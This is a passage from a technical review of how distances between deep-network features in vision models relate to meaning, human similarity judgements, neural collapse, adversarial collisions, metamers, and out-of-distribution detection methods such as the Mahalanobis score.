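*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* also compared the models with about 4.6 million human choices. In each trial, a participant saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least like the other two. To predict the choice, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of images across the 50 dimensions, found the most similar pair, and took the remaining image as the model's odd one out.

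| Dimensions used | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| All 50, untrained networks | 35.2% |
| The 25 least universal, from each model | 37% |
| The 25 most universal, from each model | 42% |
| All 50, trained models | 43.8% |

Trained models did clearly better than guessing, but not by much. People disagree about some triplets, so no measure could reach 100%. For example, a choice between a hammer, a lemon and a violin has no obvious answer.

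The more universal half of the dimensions matched human similarity judgements almost as well alone as all 50 did together. The other half contributed about as much to the model's similarities but added little to its agreement with people. That half still predicted human judgements better than chance, so its dimensions contain some information that people use, even if people could not recognise it from a page of photographs.

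These percentages come from the 50 dimensions, not the original feature vectors. Cosine or Euclidean distance between the original vectors could match human judgments better or worse, because the 50 dimensions omit some detail and weight the rest differently. The test also used only one photograph of each kind of object, so it shows whether a model places a hammer closer to a saw than to a lemon, but not whether it places two photographs of hammers closer together than a hammer and a saw.

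Models with more universal dimensions tended to agree better with people (a correlation of 0.76), partly because such models separate object categories more cleanly. Adjusting for that separation lowered the correlation to 0.58. Among untrained networks, the correlation was similar, at 0.67, even though they hardly did better than guessing. A high correlation across models therefore does not mean that any of them matches people well.

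Among the 101 models with a known accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with universality (rank correlation −0.04), and model size made no clear difference. The researchers also compared 34 convolutional networks with 21 transformers that had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, along with a few models of other designs, and found no significant difference between the types. A newer or more accurate classifier therefore does not necessarily give better distances.

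### Retraining models to match people

Retraining on human judgements might reduce much of the unhelpful variation that ordinary training leaves in the distances. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues used human similarity judgements to improve the features of existing networks. In 2025, they adjusted one model to match human judgements, then trained other models to imitate it.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compared nine of the 2025 models with the versions from before the retraining:

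| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with odd-one-out choices | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Average universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Correlation with activity in the macaque object-recognition area | 0.352 | 0.404 |

Retraining raised the models' agreement with people by almost ten percentage points. The original models were already better than the average of the 162, so retraining did more than fix poor models. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the judgements used for retraining and those used for testing. However, the models also became better at predicting activity in the monkeys' brains, which suggests that they learned something more general.

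Universality rose in eight of the nine models, although nobody had trained them to resemble other models. This fits the finding that shared dimensions are the ones people recognise. It also shows that distances in an ordinary network match human judgements much less closely than a network's distances can.

### Distances between kinds of thing

Smaller studies have checked whether the order of distances makes sense without collecting human judgements. Ponde and colleagues, who found cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars, also compared overall patterns of activation. They divided each image's 2,048 activations by their total, giving a list of proportions *P*, and did the same for the average image of a class, giving *Q*. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ:

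D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × log( P(k) / Q(k) )

Images were closest to the pattern of their own class, and cats and dogs again had the most similar patterns. However, the reference list suggests that the cat and dog photographs came from one online collection and the car photographs from another. Photographs in one collection often share a style, background or framing, which could make the cat and dog patterns more similar regardless of how similar the animals are in meaning.

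Ponde and colleagues also tested differences within one category. Sleeping and standing cats had nearly the same divergence from the average sleeping cat. Roads in Turkey were clearly further from the average Indian road than other Indian roads were. People would call all of these pictures roads, but the vehicles, plants and road markings differ. The distance therefore changed little with pose but clearly with setting, although here too the two sets of roads came from separate collections.

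In feature space, photographs of rangoli, a South Asian art form that uses geometric and floral patterns, were much less similar to one another than photographs of cats were. The same was true of microscope images. Neither is an ImageNet class, so images that people easily group together may be far apart if the network wasn't trained to group them. Ponde and colleagues used only about 100 images of each kind and two networks, so they describe their findings as indicative rather than conclusive.

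Bersch and colleagues used distances between class weights, which do not depend on a few hundred photographs. The nearest classes to "hen" were other birds, those nearest to "holster" were weapons, and those nearest to "coral reef" were sea creatures. The broad groups were similar across ResNet-50 and the other classifiers, but the exact order of neighbours varied. The neighbourhoods were different when they used a language-based measure, which applied CLIP's text network to the class names.

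One of their control experiments suggests that shared backgrounds are part of the reason. They removed the object from each photograph, filled in the gap and had the network classify what remained. Six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% by chance across the full set of models. Classes that are close together therefore tend to share backgrounds. For example, coral reefs may be near sea creatures partly because both usually appear in blue water.

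Images of a coral reef and a jellyfish can be close in feature space because of the objects or because of the water. The reason matters for measuring meaning, but not for predicting a network's mistakes. A person might say that a coral reef, as a habitat, is more like a rainforest than like a single jellyfish.

### Which layer to use

Most of the results above come from the penultimate layer. To see whether other layers give different results, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and collected labels for another 2,098 dimensions. The first two rows of the table show correlations.

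| | One tenth of the way through | Halfway | Nine tenths | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universality and agreement with odd-one-out choices, across models | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Universality and raters seeing a shared concept, across dimensions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Average universality | 0.377 | 0.349 | 0.243 | 0.196 |

Raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions at one tenth of the network's depth as semantic, and 14% as both semantic and visual. Yet early layers had the highest average universality, which fits with the colour and edge detectors that many networks learn in their first layers. Dimensions that networks share are therefore not always semantic, and the link between universality and semantic content is strongest near the end of the network.

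Across models, the correlation between universality and agreement with human choices was strongest at nine tenths of the depth, at 0.86, and fell to 0.76 at the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, nine tenths of the depth is inside the last stage, a block or two before the end. The correlation measures how well universality predicts which models agree with people more, so a higher value at one layer does not show that distances from that layer match people better. If three models agreed with people 35%, 36% and 37% of the time at one layer, and universality put them in the same order, the correlation could be close to 1. Another layer might have a much lower correlation even though every model agreed with people about 45% of the time.

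The figures show that the penultimate layer has no special status. Researchers usually choose it because it is easy to extract and feeds directly into the classifier, but the features that models share predict human choices better in slightly earlier layers. Anyone who needs distances that reflect meaning would benefit from testing several late layers on the kind of images they want to compare.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, tracked an image's nearest neighbours through the layers of four large models, a ConvNeXt classifier and three transformers. The query was a photograph of a sporting dog on grass, compared with 100,000 images by cosine distance. In an early layer, the neighbours mainly shared the query's green background. In a middle layer, they were mostly four-legged mammals, often in the same position in the frame. Late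 in ConvNeXt, they were all dogs, often of the same breed, and some were on logs or wooden floors instead of grass.

To check this on more images, Mahaut and Baroni grouped photographs by number of edges, warmth of colour and roughness of texture. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these groups with it, compared with about 15% in a random arrangement. The share fell considerably in the late layers of ConvNeXt and of the transformer trained as a classifier, but stayed high in the two models trained without class labels. For a classifier, then, distances depend less on simple visual properties in late layers than in early ones, as the history of AlexNet would suggest.

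They also measured how much the neighbours change from one layer to another. For layers A and B and a set of N images, they found each image's nearest neighbour in A, looked up that neighbour's rank in B, and calculated

Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) × average rank in B

The value is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same in both layers and close to 1 if they are unrelated. It changed smoothly with depth in the three transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt, where, compared with the middle layer, it was about 0.2 at layer 5, about 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7.

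In this set of 10,000 images, a value of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbour in one layer is on average about the 1,000th nearest in the other, and 0.3 means about the 1,500th. A few images with very different neighbours can raise this average a lot, so the typical change is probably smaller. Even so, an image's nearest neighbours can differ noticeably between adjacent layers of a convolutional network, so reporting only that features came from "a late layer" is not enough to reproduce the distances.

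The last layers can also be the wrong place to look for similarity in meaning. One of the transformers, iGPT, was trained to predict the next pixel in an image. Its middle layers placed the sporting dog near other animals, but in its late layers the dog's neighbours had no clear connection to it in meaning. Predicting a pixel requires details of colour and texture, so it makes sense that the features closest to the output would represent those details again. Late layers are a reasonable place to look for meaning in a classifier because its output is a category, but the late layers of a network trained for another purpose may be organised quite differently.

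## What late layers discard and how that affects distances

A classifier is trained only to sort photographs into the right classes, so its later layers can discard differences between photographs of the same class without losing accuracy. Two photographs can then have feature vectors that are close together even though they differ in a way that matters to the person comparing them, such as when two faces differ only in lipstick.

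### Viewpoint, style and colour

To find out how much of this variation survives at each layer, Aubry and Russell, in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered pictures from nearly 2,900 three-dimensional models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. With rendered pictures they could change one property of a scene and leave the rest alone. In each experiment they varied the model, which they call the style, and one other factor, such as its rotation or colour. They then split every feature vector, measured from the overall average, into three parts:

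feature vector = style part + factor part + remainder

The style part is the average for one model over all values of the other factor. The factor part is the average for one value, such as one angle, over all models. The remainder depends on the combination of model and value. These three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance.

The table shows the shares for AlexNet, averaged over the five kinds of object. "Viewpoint" combines experiments on rotation, position and size. The two colour rows come from separate experiments, so they do not add up with the others.

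| Source of variance | After the last pooling step | First fully connected layer | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Remainder | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Colour of the object | 23.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Colour of the background | 17.3% | 16.2% | 14.4% |

A factor's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance between pictures. After the last pooling step, the average squared distance between pictures of the same model from random viewpoints is 72% of that between pictures of random models. In the penultimate layer, it is about 51%. Giving two different models the same viewpoint reduces the average squared distance by 26% after pooling, but by only 16% in the penultimate layer.

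AlexNet's later layers reduce the influence of viewpoint but do not remove it. They do not reduce the influence of the object's colour at all, although colour is little help in telling a chair from a car. The influence of viewpoint fell less in photographs of 80 real objects, where the share due to rotation went from 35% to 30%.

Aubry and Russell also matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to rendered chairs by the similarity of their AlexNet features. With features from the last pooling step, the best match faced within 20 degrees of the correct direction for 60% of the photographs. This fell to 39% with the first fully connected layer and 26% with the penultimate layer. The earlier features would therefore be better for finding chairs in a similar pose, but the chair's design would count for less of the distance.

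### Neural collapse

The loss of variation within classes can go much further if training continues after the network has learned to classify almost every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed the penultimate features of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks through this late phase on seven data sets, including ImageNet. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

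1. The feature vectors of each class gather at their average, the class mean.
2. The class means spread out evenly. Measured from the average of all the classes, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
3. The classifier's list of weights for each class comes to point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

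Suppose a network has learned three classes, cats, dogs and cars, and has collapsed completely. The cosine between any two class means is −1/2, so the means form a triangle with equal sides. If each mean is 1 from the centre, they could lie at

cat = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), car = (−0.5, −0.87)

The distance between any two of these points is √3, or about 1.73. A tabby asleep on a sofa and a Persian cat in a garden are at distance 0, and both are exactly as far from a dog as from a car. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every pair of class means would be about 1.41 apart. The distance between two images would then show only whether they belong to the same class, which the predicted labels already show.

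According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), collapse is the best solution for deep ResNets and transformers trained with a penalty such as weight decay. But an ordinary training run may stop well short of it.

### How far real networks collapse

In a fully collapsed network, no class would be nearer to "hen" than any other. In the classifiers that Bersch and colleagues examined, the nearest classes to "hen" were other birds, so those classifiers had not collapsed completely. But small departures from even spacing are enough to preserve this ranking, so a network could be close to collapse and still have sensible neighbours.

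Papyan and colleagues measured the first three tendencies on training images, but most uses of feature distances involve new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the two, using the ratio

(average squared distance from an image to its class mean) / (average squared distance from a class mean to the centre)

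A ratio of zero means complete collapse. On training images, the ratio fell close to zero in many but not all of the networks tested. On test images, it stayed clearly above zero for every network and data set tested, so distances between new images still contain some information about differences within a class.

Hui and colleagues also consider a network trained on ten kinds of image, with five kinds labeled only "animal" and the other five only "object". If its features collapsed completely for new images too, every animal would have the same feature vector, and no classifier using these features could identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy.

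They ran a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and eight kinds of image from CIFAR-10, split into two groups of four. They trained the network to tell the two groups apart, saved copies at different points in training, then retrained each copy to tell all eight kinds apart. Copies that had collapsed further reached lower accuracy. The retraining changed every layer, so this is indirect evidence about distances, but it suggests that collapse removes distinctions that are hard to recover.

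Stopping training earlier would limit the damage without necessarily reducing accuracy. In Papyan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a ResNet classified 65.4% of test images correctly when it first fitted nearly all its training images, and 64.5% at the end of training. A DenseNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%, while a VGG network improved from 47.3% to 50.1%. On most of the smaller data sets, the extra training raised accuracy slightly.

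Taking features from an earlier layer may also help. In a small fully connected network, Hui and colleagues found that the penultimate layer collapsed most and the first layer least. But this difference will vary. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) cites work by Harun and colleagues in which how much intermediate layers collapsed depended heavily on the number of classes, the image resolution and whether training included altered copies of the images.

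Self-supervised networks train without class labels. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a weaker form of neural collapse for them, in which variation within a class needs to shrink only along the directions that separate classes. Variation in other directions can remain, and a plain Euclidean distance would include it.

Retraining on human judgements addresses a different part of the problem, the loss of similarities between classes. It helped on an odd-one-out test, but that test compared only different kinds of object, so it cannot show whether retraining restored differences within a class.

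### Feature collisions

Feature vectors can also match when the images show entirely different things. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one photograph, the source, so that its features imitated those of an unrelated photograph, the guide. If *x* is the source, *g* the guide and *f* the network up to the chosen layer, the method looks for an image x′ that minimises

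‖f(x′) − f(g)‖²

while no pixel value in x′ differs from *x* by more than a small limit. The changes were too slight for people to notice, so the result still looked like the source. When Sabour and colleagues turned its features back into a picture, the picture resembled the guide, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

Altering an image to make a network choose the wrong class can have a similar effect on distances. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of such images with those of real photographs. Most of the altered images had moved close to photographs of the wrong class, and many were far from photographs of their own class.

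### Model metamers

Sabour and colleagues started from a photograph and kept its appearance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and put no limit on how the result could look. They adjusted the noise over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where *A* is the list of activations that a natural photograph produces at one stage of a network, and *A′* is the list for the adjusted noise. They call the result a model metamer. To count as a success, it had to match the photograph's activations much better than random pairs of images match each other, and the network had to put both in the same class. The correlation between the two sets of activations was generally close to 1.

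Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a patch of noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the test, people correctly classified about 89% of unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

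Human recognition of metamers from the last stages fell to near chance for all ten standard networks tested, including ResNet-50. Many of these images looked like noise. Five of the networks were trained on data sets larger than ImageNet, but this did not solve the problem. Self-supervised networks did little better.

ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 150,528 colour values into 2,048 numbers, so many different images are bound to have nearly the same feature vector. The metamers show that the network discards much more than people ignore when they recognise objects, so images with nearly the same vector need not look like the same kind of thing. Other networks generally failed to recognise ResNet-50's late metamers too, so the classification task alone does not explain the loss. Comparing two images in several networks should therefore expose many of these false matches.

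Metamers and collisions come from a deliberate search, and a collection of ordinary photographs is unlikely to contain any. They are a greater risk when a program adjusts an image to bring its features closer to those of a target image, because the distance can become very small while the image still looks nothing like the target.

Adversarial training is the best-tested remedy. It repeatedly makes small changes to the training images that push the network towards a wrong answer, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this made metamers significantly more recognisable in all five of the networks they first compared. Random changes of the same size gave no such benefit. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and because people chose from only 16 categories, recognition looks better than it would in an open-ended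 test.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that features from adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, meaning one can roughly recover the image from them. This fits the metamer results, since two very different images cannot both be recovered from the same feature vector. But networks that better resisted adversarial changes did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

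Metamers from early stages were fully recognisable in most networks, but they also closely resembled the original photographs. Early features avoid these false matches by keeping most of the image, including details irrelevant to what it shows. Changing AlexNet's design to smooth the activation maps before shrinking them was more useful. It made metamers from the middle stages much easier to recognise, though it did little for those from the final stages.

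### Prototype networks

Some networks use feature distances to explain their decisions. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, the stored features of patches from training photographs. A user can look at the patch behind a prototype and the part of the new image that matches it. For features *z* at one position and a prototype *p*, the similarity score is

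s = log( (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε) )

where ε is a small positive constant. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a score of 9.2 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The paper found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

This explanation works only if patches with similar features also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species. They added noise to the pictures that people could not see, chosen to make a prototype match the wrong part. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but in the altered one it matched the stomach, with a higher score. The network still classified the species correctly.

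To measure how often this was possible, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes elsewhere. They then repeated the test on adversarially trained networks.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a moved match, ordinary training | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| Photographs with a moved match, adversarial training | 34.0% | 27.0% |
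| Accuracy, ordinary training | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, adversarial training | 56.3% | 58.8% |

Adversarial training prevented most of the false matches but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Few users would accept that loss if nobody is likely to tamper with their images.

In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, a common way of reducing file size, to the pictures of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks. The compression marks are barely visible, but the networks used them to help identify the species. The ResNet-18 version was right 80.2% of the time when the test pictures had the same compression, and 44.8% when they had none. In the examples shown, removing the compression also sharply reduced the similarity between a bird and its best prototype.

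Training for classification had preserved a difference that people would ignore. The same could happen whenever pictures of different classes come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem with a simple change, compressing half of the training pictures at random, whatever the species. Accuracy was then 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the similarity scores became much steadier, although some differences remained.

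### Texture, local shape and background

Features that help with classification can also place unrelated images close together in feature space. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. They concluded that such networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. Training the same network on images with altered styles made it rely more on shape.

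Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the mixed pictures had texture all over the background as well as on the object, and that adding texture also added colours and pieces of outline. They weakened one cue at a time instead of making two compete. They cut pictures into nine or 36 squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept in a test with 16 categories.

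| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP's transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Cutting pictures into 36 squares breaks up many of these parts, more than cutting them into nine does. Smoothing removes only some of the texture, so the test may understate how much the network relies on it. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a network that recognises objects mainly by texture.

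Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that two images with similar parts could be close in feature space even if the parts form different objects, though they measured accuracy rather than distances. Averaging each activation map, as ResNet-50 does, makes this more likely because it discards where the parts are. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled, with no change to its architecture. By contrast, Feather and colleagues found that training on altered styles did not make metamers easier for people to recognise.

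The cues a network relies on also vary with the kind of images it is trained on. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. In those fields, a useful distance may need to reflect texture or colour.

Background has a similar effect. Aubry and Russell tested one version of AlexNet trained on scenes and another trained on objects. In the penultimate layer, background colour accounted for 35.1% of the variance between rendered pictures of one kind of object in the scene network, compared with 14.4% in the object network. In the scene network, two different sofas would therefore be 35% closer on average, in squared distance, if they had the same background colour. That network's share was 24.3% after the last pooling step, so using earlier features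 would reduce the problem. Using a network trained on objects would reduce it further but not eliminate it, since the object classifiers that Bersch and colleagues tested also relied partly on backgrounds.

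## Feature distances for spotting unfamiliar inputs and scoring generated images

Researchers use late-layer distances for two tasks with measurable results: spotting images unlike anything in a classifier's training data and scoring generated images. If distances reflect meaning, an image of something new should lie far from every known class, and a set of good generated images should lie close to a set of real ones. Either task can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the distance formula uses them badly. Trying several formulas on one network, or one formula on several networks, helps separate the two causes.

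### The Mahalanobis score

A classifier has to choose one of its known classes even when the image shows something else. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to catch such unfamiliar images, known as out-of-distribution inputs, by their distance from the known classes:

1. Pass the training images through the network and record each one's penultimate vector f(x).
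2. Average the vectors of each class *c* to get its mean, μ(c).
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and calculate one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It describes how the features vary, separately and together, within a typical class.
4. For a new image, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, and make the smallest one negative:

M(x) = −min over c of (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))

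5. Reject the image if M(x) is below a threshold, usually one that lets through 95% of familiar images.

The term Σ⁻¹ whitens the features, so a difference counts for less in directions where members of a class vary widely. Suppose a network was trained only on cats and trucks, and has one unit that responds to fur and one that responds to round shapes. The cats have a mean of (6, 2), with a standard deviation of 2 for fur and 0.5 for round shapes. In Euclidean distance, a long-haired cat at (9, 2) is 3 from the mean and a toy cat on wheels at (6, 4) is only 2 away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are (3/2)² = 2.25 and (2/0.5)² = 16, so the score correctly rates the toy as less familiar.

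Lee and colleagues justify the formula by relating it to the softmax classifier. If every class has normally distributed features with the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. But a network can have an accurate softmax classifier without normally distributed features.

They tested the score on a ResNet with 34 layers trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

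| Score | House numbers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, several depths combined | 8.6% |
| The same, after a small change to each image's pixels that raises its score | 3.6% |

The distance did better than the class probability, but most of the improvement came from adding earlier layers. In a DenseNet, scores from earlier layers alone often separated unfamiliar images better than the final features did. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in appearance as well as meaning, so a detector can tell them apart with little information about meaning.

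### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the assumption of normally distributed classes. A statistical test had shown that the features they examined did not satisfy it. Their method scales every penultimate vector to length 1:

z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

It then measures the Euclidean distance from the new image to every training image, sorts the distances, and takes the *k*-th smallest as the score:

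r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A large value means the image has few close neighbours. For ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images per class, *k* was set to 1,000. Using a random 1% of the training images and reducing *k* to 10 worked about as well.

In the cat example, suppose the training set includes cats at (4, 2), (6, 2) and (8, 2), and *k* is 2. The table also includes a dog at (6.5, 2), although the training set contains no dogs.

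| | Activations | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the cat mean | Distance to the second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired cat | (9, 2) | 2.25 | 0.10 |
| Toy cat on wheels | (6, 4) | 16 | 0.27 |
| Dog | (6.5, 2) | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The features here record only fur and round shapes, so both methods inevitably reject the toy first and rate the dog as more familiar than the long-haired cat.

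Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. The figures are the percentages of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 97.0% | 59.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 98.5% | 68.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Textures | 55.8% | 10.9% |
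| Average | 87.4% | 54.7% |

Both scores used the same features, so missing information cannot explain why the Mahalanobis score did so much worse. But the scores differ in two ways, since they measure distance differently and the standard Mahalanobis score does not scale the vectors to length 1. Without scaling, the nearest-neighbour score's error on a second ResNet-50 rose by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which put them far from one another even when they pointed in similar directions.

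That second network had learned by contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. Its features lowered the average error from 54.7% to 38.5% with the same formula, so both the features and the formula had room for improvement. The better network still accepted 59% of the photographs from Places as familiar, perhaps because scenes contain many of the objects that ImageNet classifiers know.

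### Normalising before measuring

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to the lengths of the feature vectors. In SwinV2, a transformer, these lengths varied far more than they would if the classes were normally distributed with a shared covariance. Images with short vectors were scored as familiar regardless of their content. Plain black or other single-colour images often produce small activations, so the detector could mistake them for familiar objects.

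Their correction divides every vector by its length before calculating the class means, the covariance and the distances. They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives average errors, again with 95% of familiar images accepted.

| Network | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
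| ConvNeXtV2-L, ImageNet only | 48.9% | 41.7% | 36.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 30.8% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-L14, a transformer pretrained on captioned images | 29.9% | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

For the contrastive ResNet-50, dividing each image's feature vector by its length turned a useless detector into a moderately good one, so the features already contained the necessary information. The formula still matters after scaling. The nearest-neighbour score also uses vectors of length 1, but its average error was 14 points higher than that of Mahalanobis++.

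Normalising did not help three of the networks, including the ordinary ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score also beat nearest neighbours, the reverse of Sun and colleagues' result. The two studies used differently trained copies of ResNet-50 and different test images, so knowing that features come from a ResNet-50 is not enough to predict which distance will work.

Pretraining made as much difference as the distance formula. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a collection with many more categories, roughly halved the error of ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network, with Mahalanobis++. Some of that gain may come from the network having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar things. Networks pretrained on captions had no clear advantage over the best ones pretrained on category labels. ConvNeXtV2-L had the lowest error of the 44 networks, 18.4%, on NINCO, a test set that its makers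 checked for stray familiar objects.

In later work, the choice of formula depends more on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that performance varied strongly with the features, and replaced full normalisation with an adjustable version that can be tuned on familiar images alone. *MahaVar* (2026) also considers how much an image's distances vary across the known classes. A familiar image should be much closer to one class mean than to the others, while an unfamiliar one may be about equally far from them all.

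*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on small convolutional networks and transformers. For unfamiliar images close to the training classes, the best detectors on convolutional networks used the gaps between class scores. Methods based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images differed more from those classes. Which detectors would suit a network could be predicted from eight measures of neural collapse. When this relationship was learned on VGG-13 and used to choose detectors for ResNet-18, their shortfall from the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector.

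Studies disagree on whether collapse itself helps detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that draws vectors towards their class means, makes detection worse. Harun and colleagues, whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, found that stronger collapse improved detection.

### Why a new meaning can land near a known class

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Fur, legs and ears are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and cats and dogs overlapped in its feature space. The Mahalanobis score ranked a familiar image above a dog only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

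Li and colleagues divide the errors of the Mahalanobis score into two main kinds. To measure how much of the error came from the features, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from two ResNets and two transformers trained on ImageNet. Even with examples of unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has in advance, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets from the familiar images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might do better than a flat one, but such a boundary would be hard to find without examples of what to reject.

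The second kind of error comes from the distance. The features may separate familiar from unfamiliar images in a few directions, but the distance also adds up differences in many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best 32 for one test set made detection worse on textures and on photographs of species. A better distance formula can therefore use much more of the information in the features, but no single weighting works for every kind of unfamiliar image.

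Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is another explanation for the same weakness. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes it as the idea that detectors respond mostly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. If so, a detector using a network trained on horses but not zebras would flag a zebra only if its stripes weakened the usual horse features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that detectors consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not represent well.

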